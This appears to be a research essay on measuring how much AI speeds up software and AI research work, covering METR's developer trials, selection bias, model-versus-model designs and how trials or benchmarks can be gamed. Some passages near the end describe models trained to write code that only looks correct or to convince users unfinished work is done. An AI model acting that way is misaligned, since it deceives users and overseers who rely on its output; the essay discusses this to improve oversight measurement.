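Withheld tasks are harder to bound because METR does not know how many there are, only what share of developers withheld some. If 40% of developers each withhold a quarter of their tasks, only 10% of all tasks are missing.

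TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, attempted a rough correction. TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it had helped the tasks and the developer that benefited most in the data. This raised the estimated time saving from 6% to 20%, which is equivalent to a 1.25x speedup. TFD chose values that favored a large speedup, but gains on the missing tasks might still fall outside the range the trial observed.

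The table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. It starts from TFD's overall estimate of a 6% saving, or 1.06x, for the tasks in the data.

| Share of tasks missing | True factor if AI speeds them up 1.5x | If 3x | If 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10x | 1.18x | 1.33x |
| 30% | 1.18x | 1.45x | 2.08x |
| 50% | 1.26x | 1.79x | 3.26x |

METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which makes the bottom row unlikely. With 30% of tasks missing, AI would have to make people almost nine times as fast on the missing ones for the true factor to reach 2x. That seems unlikely across nearly a third of their work with the tools of late 2025, though some developers expect gains of that size on particular tasks.

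Future trials could narrow the range cheaply by asking developers to list the tasks they withhold and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The forecasts may be wrong, but researchers would know how many tasks were missing and could check how accurate similar forecasts were for the tasks developers did submit.

Trials can monitor participants for forbidden use of AI. Paskov and colleagues report suggestions from people who run such trials, including providing restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and ending with an "amnesty" in which participants can admit violations without penalty. Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services through a browser extension, checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, and asked participants about their use. Of the participants in the two-week group who finished the study, 81% had fully complied. These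 checks could have missed someone who used an AI service other than ChatGPT on a phone, unless that person admitted it, which might have cost them the bonus.

Some practitioners favor excluding people who break the rules. This can bring back the selection problem, because those who cheat probably expect AI to help them most. Keeping them in their assigned group and correcting for the measured rate of cheating is usually better. Strict monitoring can also discourage people from joining, and it can't show what would have happened on a task that a developer kept out of the trial.

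### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

METR concluded that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers, because the people and tasks most likely to be missing are those with the largest expected gains. This holds only if expected gains correlate with actual gains. If developers had no idea where AI helps, withholding the tasks they most want to use AI for would be like withholding tasks at random, and would not bias the estimate.

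The evidence suggests that developers have some idea which tasks AI will help with most. In both trials, AI did better on the tasks where developers had forecast the largest savings, but the differences were much smaller than they had expected. So the bias is probably in the direction METR gives, and it may be modest. Nate Rush told Davison that he would like future work to explore how developers' expectations of AI affect their use of it, which would also help to settle this question.

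People can also refuse to work without AI for reasons unrelated to speed, and the comments METR published show a mixture of motives. The developer with the 20-hour tasks was thinking of time. Another, invited back from the first trial, was torn because "I really like using AI!" A third compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which could be about saving time or avoiding effort.

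Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor afterwards despite the slowdown, so people can be reluctant to give up AI even when it does not save them time. If some developers refuse to work without AI because they enjoy using it, and their speedup is the same as other developers', their absence does not bias the estimate. If AI slows them down, their absence makes the measured speedup too high.

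Lost skill makes a trial's result harder to interpret. Bowley reads the refusals as a sign that developers have become reliant on AI. Suppose a programmer could do a task by hand in two hours in 2024, but now needs two and a half because she is out of practice, and takes two hours with AI. A trial today would correctly find that AI makes her 1.25 times as fast as she is without it, but she is no faster than she was in 2024. The comparison with 2024 matters more to someone watching for AI R&D acceleration, because a research group that has only become dependent on AI is not producing results any faster.

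METR's account includes no test of developers' skills without AI, so we don't know how much those skills declined, if at all. A few months of heavy AI use seem unlikely to do much damage to the skills of developers with a median of ten years' experience, but the effect could grow over time. Researchers could check by giving a panel of developers comparable short exercises without AI every year.

A bias toward low values would put the average of many such trials below the true speedup, but a single estimate can still land above it by chance. The returning developers' 1.22x is an especially weak lower bound because their interval includes a slowdown. METR's claim is best read as a judgement that selection lowered the estimate more than the other problems raised it. That is probably right, given how many developers reported withholding tasks, but the true speedup could still have been below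 1.22x.

### The refusal rate as a signal

If developers refuse to work without AI because it makes them much faster, the number who refuse might warn of acceleration. This number is quick and cheap to collect, since researchers need only ask developers whether they would take part in a trial on stated terms. It also becomes available when ordinary trials start to fail. METR saw refusals increase within months of agents becoming common, while its measured speedups remained too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

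However, a refusal rate depends on pay, enjoyment and habit as well as speed. Pay fell by two thirds between METR's two trials, so nobody can tell how much of the increase in refusals came from better AI. People would also refuse to work without a search engine or a familiar editor, but that wouldn't show that either was currently accelerating their work. The rate is also a poor measure of the size of a speedup. A developer may turn down a trial whether she expects AI to make her 1.5 times or five times as fast, and once nearly everyone refuses, the rate can barely rise further.

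Asking developers how much extra pay they would need to work without AI would provide more information. Suppose a developer values her time at $150 an hour, and a task takes her two hours with AI. If AI makes her 1.25 times as fast, the task takes an extra half hour by hand, worth $75. If AI makes her twice as fast, it takes an extra two hours, worth $300. A developer who demands $300 extra to work without AI may therefore believe that AI doubles her speed, or she may believe that it makes her 1.25 times as fast and want another $225 because she dislikes working by hand.

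Researchers could offer the same panel of developers payments to work without AI every few months and carry out a random selection of the offers, so that a careless answer might cost a developer money. The answers would be more reliable than hypothetical ones, such as when OpenAI's researchers said they would trade 40% of headcount to keep their agents. If developers' dislike of working by hand stayed constant, a rise in the payment they required would reflect a rise in how much they believe AI speeds them up. But the habit of using AI probably strengthens while models improve, and the first trial showed that developers can believe AI speeds them up when it measurably slows them down.

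A sudden rise in the pay developers demand to work without AI, or in refusals at constant pay, would therefore be a reason to look more closely but weak grounds for pausing a training run. Researchers could also use these measures to judge how far to trust their trials. If 5% of invited developers decline because of the restriction on AI, the estimate may need only a small correction, but if 60% do, a measured speedup of 1.1x is no evidence that acceleration is slow.

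## Trials that do not require working without AI

If participants refuse to work without AI, researchers can make the period without it shorter or better paid, or they can let everyone keep AI and randomly assign only the model each person uses. METR considered the first approach in February 2026 and piloted the second later that year.

### The designs METR listed in February

One of the three kinds of experiment that METR listed as options is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. METR expects better compliance, because a developer who won't give up AI on half her tasks for months might do so for two days. But each person would contribute less data. Developers in the first trial worked for about 31 hours each. If they had worked for only 16 hours each, or about eight tasks, METR would have needed 31 developers instead of 16 to complete 246 tasks. A short trial also gives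 people little time to learn a new tool.

Another option is to give every participant the same task, with or without AI. Developers then can't withhold the tasks that suit AI best or write tasks with AI in mind. But they also lose the advantage of knowing the code, so a fixed task will probably show a larger benefit from AI than the same people's daily work would. The result also depends heavily on which task is chosen, as the 2.3x speedup on Peng and colleagues' simple web server suggests. AI companies could train their models on a task once they know it.

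METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks. This would stop people from holding back individual tasks and make hours easier to count. Researchers could compare everything a person finishes in a week with the hours she worked, even if she ran several agents at once. But METR expects fewer developers to join, since each would have a 50% chance of losing AI completely. Some of those who lose it may then quit, and those who remain would no longer be comparable to the group with AI.

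### METR's pilot with two models

All three designs keep a group that works without AI, but everyone had AI in the pilot that METR published on November 30. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose, so the task is a small piece of real AI research engineering.

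People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x (8 / 4.4). METR labels the note an unpolished update that may not reflect the views of the whole organization. The pilot covered one task and one pair of models, so it is better evidence that such a trial is practical than that newer models generally bring gains of this size.

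The calculation uses two curves, each showing how performance rises with hours of work. If O(t) is the performance of the Opus 4.6 group after t hours and F(t) is that of the Fable 5 group, the speedup is

8 / t*, where t* is the time at which F(t*) = O(8)

This removes two problems with METR's earlier trials. Participants don't have to finish their tasks, so abandoned tasks can't distort the result. Both groups are also compared at the same level of performance, so people can't appear faster by stopping at a worse solution.

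However, the estimate becomes imprecise when the curves are flat. Suppose scores rise by 10 points each time the hours double, and the standard error of the difference between the groups is 3 points. That error equals 0.3 doublings of time, so a measured speedup of 1.8x has a 95% interval of 1.2x to 2.7x. If scores rise by only 5 points per doubling, the same 3-point error widens the interval to 0.8x to 4.1x. A good fixed task therefore leaves room for steady improvement throughout the eight hours.

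If an agent works alone for three hours while its user sleeps, a trial that counts active human time presumably excludes those hours. This is reasonable for measuring how much a person can get done, but the pace of research also depends on time spent waiting. A model that needs half the human attention but twice the running time may not produce a result any sooner.

A fixed task may also miss some of what AI does for researchers. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% at least 16. A participant with a single script to speed up has fewer uses for 16 agents than a researcher with several projects.

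Randomizing people also makes precision expensive. The next table shows what a repeat of the pilot would achieve if it again found a 1.8x speedup. It assumes that people's times vary as much as task times did in METR's first trial and that each person earns $1,200 for eight hours.

| Participants | 95% interval around 1.8x | Participants' pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8x to 3.9x | $12,000 |
| 20 | 1.05x to 3.1x | $24,000 |
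| 40 | 1.2x to 2.6x | $48,000 |
| 80 | 1.4x to 2.4x | $96,000 |

The assumed variation may be too small for research tasks. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts on designing and running experiments, found large differences in performance between people.

Researchers could give each participant two different tasks, one to do with the older model and one with the newer model, and randomize which task goes with which model. Differences in speed between people would then partly cancel out. If a person's times on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs only a quarter of the participants and half of the total hours of a trial with one task per person. People may apply what they learned on the first task to the second, so the order has to be random too.

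### What a comparison between models estimates

A model-versus-model trial measures the gain from replacing one model with another, whereas Anthropic's 2x threshold refers to the gain over having no AI. If both models tripled people's speed, the trial would measure a speedup of 1x.

To get the full speedup, one has to multiply the result by the older model's own speedup:

speedup over no AI = (newer over older) × (older over no AI)

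If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast on the pilot's task as they would have been without AI, Fable 5 made them about 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 instead slowed them to 0.84 times their speed without AI, as early-2025 tools slowed METR's developers, Fable 5 made them 1.5 times as fast. The pilot alone can't distinguish between these cases.

For a warning signal, measuring a change in AI's effect can be more useful than measuring its level. Detecting a 1.25x change by comparing two separate trials takes about 970 tasks in total. A single trial that randomly assigns one of two models to each task can detect a gain of the same size with about 242 tasks. It also compares the models in the same month, which rules out differences caused by changes in participants or ordinary software between trials.

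Refusals should also be rarer, because a developer who won't work without AI may accept a model from four months ago. This advantage will shrink as the gap between the models grows. Someone used to giving an agent a whole day's work may find a year-old model almost as frustrating as having none.

### Multiplying trials into a long series

A research group could run a randomized trial comparing each important new model with the previous one, then multiply the speedups. If each of four new models makes people 1.3 times as fast as the one before, people using the last will be 1.3⁴, or about 2.9, times as fast as they were with the model that preceded all four. No participant has to use anything older than the previous model.

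Errors accumulate along the chain, as they do in a comparison of two separate trials. On the log scale, if the links are independent and equally precise:

standard error of the chain = √(number of links) × standard error of one link

If each of four links has a standard error of 0.15, the chain's standard error is 0.30. The 95% interval then runs from 0.56 to 1.8 times the estimate, or from 1.6x to 5.1x for the estimate of 2.9x. With nine links, the interval would run from 0.41 to 2.4 times the estimate.

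A chain of trials can reveal growth that the individual trials miss. A single result of 1.3x with a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale has a 95% interval of 0.97x to 1.74x, which includes no effect. Four such results in a row multiply to a gain of about 2.9x, which is 3.5 standard errors from no effect. A laboratory that judged each trial separately would find them all inconclusive and miss this gain.

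This design needs many participants. With the variation assumed above, a standard error of 0.15 requires about 68 people per link, so four links require about 270 people and $330,000 in pay. One direct comparison of the first and last models using all 270 people would be four times as precise as the four links combined, with a range of 0.86 to 1.16 times the estimate. But its result would arrive only at the end, too late to warn of a jump that came with the second model.

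Systematic errors are harder to deal with, because they don't cancel. If every trial overstates the gain by 5%, a chain of four overstates it by 22%. One likely error would instead understate the gain, because people know the older model well and are new to the latest one. Suppose each model would make people 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor after a few months of practice, but inexperience reduces the measured gain to 1.25 times. A chain of four trials would then show people becoming 2.4 times as fast, when practiced users have really become 5.1 times as fast.

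The chain also depends on gains carrying over between tasks and users. Researchers have to replace a task once models do it almost perfectly, so different links will often involve different tasks.

| | Second model over first | Third over second | Third over first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2x | 1x | 2x |
| Task B | 1x | 2x | 2x |

The third model is twice as fast as the first on both tasks. If researchers use task A for the first trial and task B for the second, the chain gives 4x, but with the tasks reversed it gives 1x. The overestimate is more likely, because researchers will tend to drop a task when new models stop making a difference on it and switch to one where they still do.

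AI's usefulness in research varies widely between tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models for users. Success rates for agents working alone don't translate directly into speedups for people, but the variation makes it doubtful that a gain measured on one optimization script applies to everything a research team does.

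Researchers can test the assumption that gains carry over by using the old and new tasks side by side for one round, or by occasionally comparing the newest model with one from two steps back. If the assumption holds, the gain in the direct comparison should match the product of the two single-step gains. This check is weak, because with a standard error of 0.15 in each of the three trials, it would reliably detect only a mismatch of about 2.1x or more.

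### Performance as spending rises

Research costs include AI and computing as well as labor. In the pilot, a Fable 5 user reached the same point as the Opus 4.6 group with 3.6 fewer hours of work, worth $540 at $150 an hour. If she also used $540 more in AI and computing, the newer model saved time but no money. An AI company in a race may accept that trade. But if its computing budget is fixed, her extra experiments leave less computing for her colleagues.

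In July, METR proposed measuring performance against total spending, with separate curves for what people achieve alone, what AI agents achieve alone, and what they achieve together. To put the curves on one graph, researchers have to convert labor, AI usage and experiments into the same unit, usually dollars, as METR (2026) explains in a later note. Agents achieve more for the same money up to a certain budget, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, and people achieve more beyond it.

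METR estimated the first two curves for the NanoGPT speedrun. In interviews, two leading contributors described the work behind six of their improvements, and an AI model estimated the work behind other entries. Together, these sources suggested that people need about 16 hours to cut training time by 1%, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six AI models work alone from a record set in March 2026, spending up to $10,000 on each run.

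When METR rechecked the solutions, it found that Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 worth of human work on the speedrun since 2024. METR concluded that agents working alone had barely affected progress on the speedrun.

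The horizon depends heavily on the assumed price of human work. For Opus 4.8, it is $3,300 if each 1% gain costs $2,500 of human work, $14,400 if it costs $10,000, and only $120 if it costs $1,000. The first two horizons correspond to almost the same gain, 1.3% to 1.4%. The ranking of the best two models also changes at the lowest price, where they differ by only $40.

Agents have since improved. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR's runs did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. In October, *TasteVal* found that on four of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than people, and at lower cost, at every budget tested. The curves for agents and people never cross on these tasks, so there is no horizon to report. METR had anticipated this and suggested reporting the price of a 1% gain from agents instead, as it had done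 for people.

The third curve, which combines people and AI, matters most for measuring how AI speeds up researchers, but METR has drawn it only as a hypothetical. According to the assessment that thezvi quotes, Anthropic staff told METR that AI accelerates their research mainly by assisting people, and less through work that agents do alone. The combined curve should be at least as high as the other two if people use AI wisely, but METR's first trial shows that they don't always. METR says an experiment comparing people with and without AI would be very informative but difficult to organize.

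Such an experiment would have to give everyone the same starting code, randomly assign AI access, and record all spending on labor, AI and computing. It would also have to save and score people's solutions along the way, since a final score gives only one point on the curve. A third group could consist of agents working alone, which would require no recruitment. Comparing that group with the people using AI would show how much the people add.

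The NanoGPT speedrun would be a poor choice of task. A person without AI would take 16 hours to improve the record by 1%, so they would improve it by about 0.5% in an eight-hour day. METR reran each of its agents' claimed improvements at least 40 times to separate real gains from noise. Following people until they had each spent $10,000 would take about 67 hours per person without AI, and a trial with two groups of 20 people would cost $400,000. Few people are qualified to take part. The speedrun has had 38 contributors, and ten of them account for 90% of the progress.

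Luck would add more noise, because the two contributors estimated that single improvements had taken them between 5 and 40 hours, and most of their time went into ideas that failed. A less polished script, which an experienced engineer can improve substantially in a day, would give much clearer curves. But AI may help more with easy improvements than with the difficult ones that remain at the frontier.

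A trial that compares an older model with a newer one would not need a group working without AI. METR's pilot already compares two combined curves, measured in hours. Adding the cost of AI and computing would make it the kind of comparison METR proposed in July, but with the older model as the baseline.

### Delaying access inside a laboratory

The people whose speed matters most for AI R&D acceleration work at AI companies, often with models that nobody outside the company can use. The staged rollout by lottery could shorten the lag, and it would also be a model-versus-model trial with these people as participants. Medical researchers use a similar method, called a stepped-wedge trial, when a hospital group can't introduce a treatment everywhere at once.

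Researchers would first list their upcoming tasks and forecast how long each would take, as in METR's developer trials. Half of the researchers, chosen by lottery, would then get the new model on the first day. The rest would use the current model for two weeks before getting the new one, so nobody would have to work without AI.

With 500 researchers, the trial would reliably detect a gain as small as 1.11x over the current model, making it more sensitive than any trial METR has run. The smallest gain it would reliably detect with 100 researchers is 1.26x. These estimates assume that each researcher records the time for five tasks in those two weeks, that task times vary as much as in METR's first trial, and that lasting differences between people add a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale.

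The two-week trial would show whether people write code or set up experiments faster, but it would show little about whole research projects, because few start and finish in that time. It would also measure only what people gain while they are still learning to use the model.

Spillover between colleagues can bias the result in either direction. If someone with the new model fixes a shared tool, the people still waiting for the model benefit too. If the true gain is 1.5x and the waiting group receives a quarter of it on the log scale, the trial would measure 1.36x. But people with the new model may run more experiments and take computing power from the others. If that slows the waiting group by 10% and there is no other spillover, the measured gain would be 1.67x.

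The company can reduce spillover by randomizing whole teams instead of individuals and giving each team a fixed share of computing power. This makes the estimate less precise, because people on the same team work under similar conditions. With 50 teams of ten, the smallest gain that the trial can reliably detect rises from 1.11x to 1.15x if the correlation between teammates' results is 0.1, and to 1.22x if it is 0.3. A trial within one company still can't measure how much faster the whole company progresses, because teams also depend on each other's discoveries.

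Delaying access to a new model loses little work compared with taking AI away. If the new model makes people 1.25 times as fast as the current one, 250 people who wait two weeks lose about 100 person-weeks of work. That is about two person-years, or $600,000 at $150 an hour. A company that would have introduced the model in stages anyway loses no extra work by choosing the order at random. If it wants its most urgent project to go first, it can exempt that team from the lottery, but then it won't learn how the model affects that team.

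Secrecy is a greater obstacle to publishing such a trial than to running it. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the October assessment were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The published result of a delayed-access trial could be just one factor, its interval and the number of people. An outside reviewer could run the lottery, keep the analysis plan and confirm the figure without publishing anything about how the model works. Outside review would also prevent a company from reporting only the trials whose results it liked. However, competitors would learn from even a single factor that a strong unreleased model exists.

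No laboratory appears to have reported a trial of this kind by the end of November 2026. OpenAI's November report relies on agent usage, estimated success rates and surveys. Anthropic gave METR data including benchmark scores, code counts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, but the public summary lists no randomized comparison. Anthropic redacted the detailed list, which could include an unpublished trial.

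## Why trials are hard to optimize against

Productivity trials are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, but their main advantage is that they are harder to optimize against. A measure is hard to optimize against to the extent that people can improve it only by improving the thing it stands for. If a measure is easy to optimize against, its score becomes less informative once AI companies start trying to raise it.

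A benchmark has fixed tasks and an automatic scoring rule, so a company can have its model attempt those tasks, or close imitations of them, thousands of times and reinforce whatever raises the score. METR's developer trials instead measured how long people took to do their own upcoming work. A company can't train a model on next month's bug reports, and getting a result requires people to do the work. The direct way to improve the result is therefore to make people faster.

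### Testing the argument

A company can raise its benchmark score without training on the benchmark's questions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and that the gains are greatest where answers are easy to verify. Benchmarks also need answers that a computer can check, so they contain the kind of work this training rewards. Naam describes this as a selection bias toward clear-cut tasks over messy ones. Scores can therefore rise faster than usefulness even if nobody intends it, although Bengio and colleagues say companies do sometimes optimize for benchmarks in ways that carry over poorly to real applications.

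Trials use tasks that nobody has done yet, so an AI can't look up the finished solution. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that when METR tested an AI agent on old tasks from its first trial, the agent sometimes found the human developer's solution online, and METR had to exclude those attempts. But future tasks resemble past ones, and a company could train heavily on the well-known projects whose maintainers take part in trials. The trial would correctly measure that those maintainers work faster, but the gain might not extend to other code, let alone to AI research.

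People can also finish sooner by doing worse work, and a trial that measures only time will miss this. *Principles and Guidelines* includes speed among the metrics that models can improve without improving human skill. Suppose AI cuts a two-hour task to one hour but leaves a flaw that takes 45 minutes to fix three months later. The trial records a 2x speedup, but the true speedup is 120/105, or 1.14x. METR's first trial reduced this problem by using projects with strict reviewers and counting the time developers spent on corrections after review. But reviewers don't catch everything, and a model trained to win users' approval could become good at writing code that only looks right.

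A model that is pleasant to use might also lead people to report fewer hours than they worked. The first trial suggests this risk is modest. Its participants believed AI had made them faster, but the hours they reported showed a slowdown.

A speedup factor is a ratio, so a company can also raise it by slowing down the comparison group. The company has little influence over people who work without AI, but in a trial that compares two models, it often supplies both. If stricter safety filters make people take 10% longer with the older model, the measured speedup from the newer one rises by a factor of 1.1, even though the newer model hasn't improved. Researchers can prevent this by getting the company to keep both models and their filters unchanged for the whole trial.

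### Code that passes tests but is not ready to merge

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of the benchmark tasks that take a skilled person an hour, yet the developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI. To find out why, METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 of the trial's tasks on its own. These tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), which is consistent with its benchmark results.

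METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand, and none was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one did not work correctly.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring an agent's solution up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Compared with 1.3 hours by hand, even 42 minutes would be a speedup of about 1.9x, which is hard to reconcile with the measured slowdown. But METR calls these estimates very rough, and they leave out the time a developer spends writing the request, waiting for the agent and deciding whether its draft is worth keeping.

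A larger METR study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. The maintainers also rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their benchmark score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because they had only one attempt, while a person can revise a change after feedback.

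Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was judged by tests, but about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. If horizons double every four months, this sixfold difference amounts to ten or eleven months of progress. If the difference stayed constant, the benchmark would still be a useful early indicator, because models could be expected to reach the same level of usefulness most of a year later. A widening gap would be more worrying, since it could mean that companies were increasingly training models to pass tests. METR found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. This is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the difference falls to about 4 points, well within chance, if one includes only models that were the best available at release.

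The gap also has causes unrelated to optimization. In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) suggests that a model may have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before people can accept its work without careful checking. He also points out that a developer who hands one task to an AI may lose knowledge she needs for the next. So the slowdown and the rejected code show that benchmark scores can overstate usefulness, but they don't show that companies inflated the scores.

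METR thinks newer tools probably speed developers up more than early-2025 tools did. The quality of AI-assisted work has also improved in places. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source project curl, said in 2025 that worthless AI-written security reports were overwhelming it. By April 2026 these had stopped, and he was getting more and more good reports, almost all written with AI's help, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

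High scores still do not guarantee work of a professional standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Such models could still speed people up a great deal, since a person can correct their work, but finding out how much requires measuring the people who use them.

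### Manipulating a trial without changing the model

It is harder to train a model to score higher in a trial than on a benchmark, but a trial's score may be easier to manipulate without changing the model. Outsiders who doubt a published benchmark score can often rerun the test cheaply, but repeating a trial takes months.

The sponsor, which pays for the trial, can influence who takes part, and AI will probably help newcomers to a project more than people who have maintained it for years. The sponsor can also influence which tasks count. In the earlier example of a developer with ten tasks, a sponsor could get a speedup of either 1.1x or 3x by choosing the tasks.

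A sponsor can also measure many outcomes and report only the most convenient one. If AI affects none of ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The sponsor can also leave unwelcome results unpublished. Suppose it runs four trials as precise as METR's first, and AI's true speedup is 1.25x. The lowest of the four estimates will typically be about 1.15x and the highest about 1.36x, so the sponsor can make the speedup look smaller or larger than it is by publishing only one.

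A company that sells coding tools wants a trial to show a large speedup, but one that has promised costly safeguards if the speedup reaches 2x may prefer a small one. Trials are hard to optimize against only when the goal is to push the result up. A company could easily make the speedup look smaller by giving participants little training with the tool, recruiting only experts on code they know by heart, or running a very small trial. A trial of 25 tasks would probably miss a true speedup of 1.5x, and the company could then truthfully announce that it had found no significant effect.

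Preregistration makes much of this visible. Before collecting data, researchers put a dated plan in a public registry, giving the sample size, the rules for including people and tasks, the main outcome and the analysis. Readers can then see whether the researchers switched outcomes or dropped inconvenient tasks, and can ask about registered trials whose results were never reported. If the plan gives the minimum detectable effect, it also lets them see when a trial is too small to serve as a warning. But a company could still register a biased design, such as a trial of veteran developers on familiar code, and carry it out exactly as planned.

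Researchers can also make mistakes and debatable choices during the analysis. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence from the social and behavioral sciences that only about one third of reanalyses closely match the original results. It recommends that researchers share enough information for others to repeat the work, which may conflict with secrecy when the trial is run inside an AI company.

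An independent evaluator can do the random assignment, hold the data and publish the result even if the company objects. How much this helps depends on the agreement between them. For the October assessment of its research pace, Anthropic could redact any information that was not public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing information. Anthropic therefore could not hide that it had made redactions, though readers still could not check the evidence.

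For Claude Opus 5.5, METR drafted a summary of its evaluation, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The agreement was unpaid, which removes one reason to please the company. But an evaluator still needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model, unless the law or a long-term contract guarantees that access.

OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and publicly report indicators of AI-driven research acceleration. Such a rule would make it harder for companies to keep quiet about an unwelcome trend. But OpenAI chose the indicators in its own November report, which it calls a partial picture. The rule would work better if it named the indicators in advance, since companies could otherwise drop the ones that started to look bad.

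### When the outcome is a count

Preregistration and outside evaluators do little to protect a trial if its main outcome is easy to inflate. Many companies judge programmers' productivity by counting pull requests, the code changes that programmers submit for review. A programmer can double this count by splitting every change in two.

He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers under a "2x" mandate and found pull requests at 2.09 times their baseline. A result this close to the target would be expected if developers had split up their work to meet it, but also if AI had really doubled their output. Longer working hours could have contributed too. The pull request count alone therefore does not prove gaming.

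Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads showed no corresponding increase. A warning threshold set at a doubling of output would be crossed by activity (2.8x) but not by releases (1.3x). This gap does not prove gaming either, since testing and review may be holding up releases, or each release may contain more improvements than before.

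Extra output can slow a project down because somebody has to read it. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, reported by Help Net Security, respondents estimated that about a quarter of submitted code changes were low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors. Some of the AI-generated changes are presumably good, so these figures overstate the waste, but anyone who measures output by counting submissions still counts the bad ones as a gain.

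METR's developer trials avoid the splitting problem because participants list their tasks before the random draw. According to Becker and colleagues, earlier field studies that counted output found increases of 14% to 51%. Those studies covered other people and tools, so the slowdown METR measured does not show that the counts were wrong. METR's measure also leaves out the time that reviewers spend. If AI saves a developer 30 minutes but adds 20 minutes to her reviewer's work, the trial still records a gain of 30 minutes.

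### Fixed tasks can become targets

Fixed-task trials prevent developers from withholding tasks, but they share one of the main weaknesses of benchmarks, which is that companies can train models on similar tasks. In METR's pilot, participants tried to make a fine-tuning script run faster. A computer can score this automatically by timing the script, so a company could collect thousands of slow scripts and train a model to speed them up.

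If this training reduced the time people needed to match the older model's eight-hour result from 4.4 hours to one hour, the measured speedup would rise from 1.8x to 8x, although most AI research would go no faster. Such training can't explain the pilot's result, because Anthropic released Fable 5 months before METR published the task. It could affect a repeat of the trial with a later model.

The task is hard to keep secret because participants have to describe it to the AI, so the company that runs the model receives the description and often the code as well. A contract can forbid the company to train on this material, but outsiders would have trouble detecting a violation. Researchers could write a new task for every trial, but that would make results harder to compare over time.

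Researchers could also test an old task and a new one side by side. If the latest model helps much more with the old task, the company may have trained on it. Like any comparison of two effects, this needs about four times the usual sample. AI may suit one task better than the other, so researchers would also need earlier results for both, perhaps from an older model.

Model-versus-model trials on people's own work avoid both problems. Nobody has to work without AI, and companies have no fixed task to train on. People's own tasks vary more than a shared exercise, which reduces precision, but assigning a model to each task rather than each person recovers much of it. This design seems the better compromise for a warning signal that companies have a reason to influence. A fixed task is still useful if researchers use it only once, before any company knows what it is.

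### Whether faster trials would lose the advantage

Trials are hard to optimize against partly because of their weaknesses, which are high cost, low statistical power and lag. To train against a measure, a company needs to compare many versions of a model, most of which differ only slightly. If one version makes people 2% faster than another, METR's design would need about 30,000 tasks to detect the difference, which would cost about $9 million at $300 per task. No company could train a model this way, even if the trial measured the wrong thing. A cheaper and faster trial would be somewhat easier to optimize against.

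The loss is small for the trials that researchers have proposed so far. A trial with rolling enrolment that completed 600 tasks a year would need the full year's data to reliably detect a speedup of about 1.15x. A company may learn from that result whether its recent models helped people, but the result contains far too little information to guide training.

Trials would be much easier to optimize against if a company ran them on its own customers. It could randomly assign versions of a model to millions of users and compare how quickly they accept its suggestions or finish a session. These experiments can give precise results within days, but they measure only a proxy for productivity. A model could shorten sessions by convincing users that unfinished work is done. Replacing participants with AI agents that imitate them would create a similar problem, because the trial would then be a benchmark.

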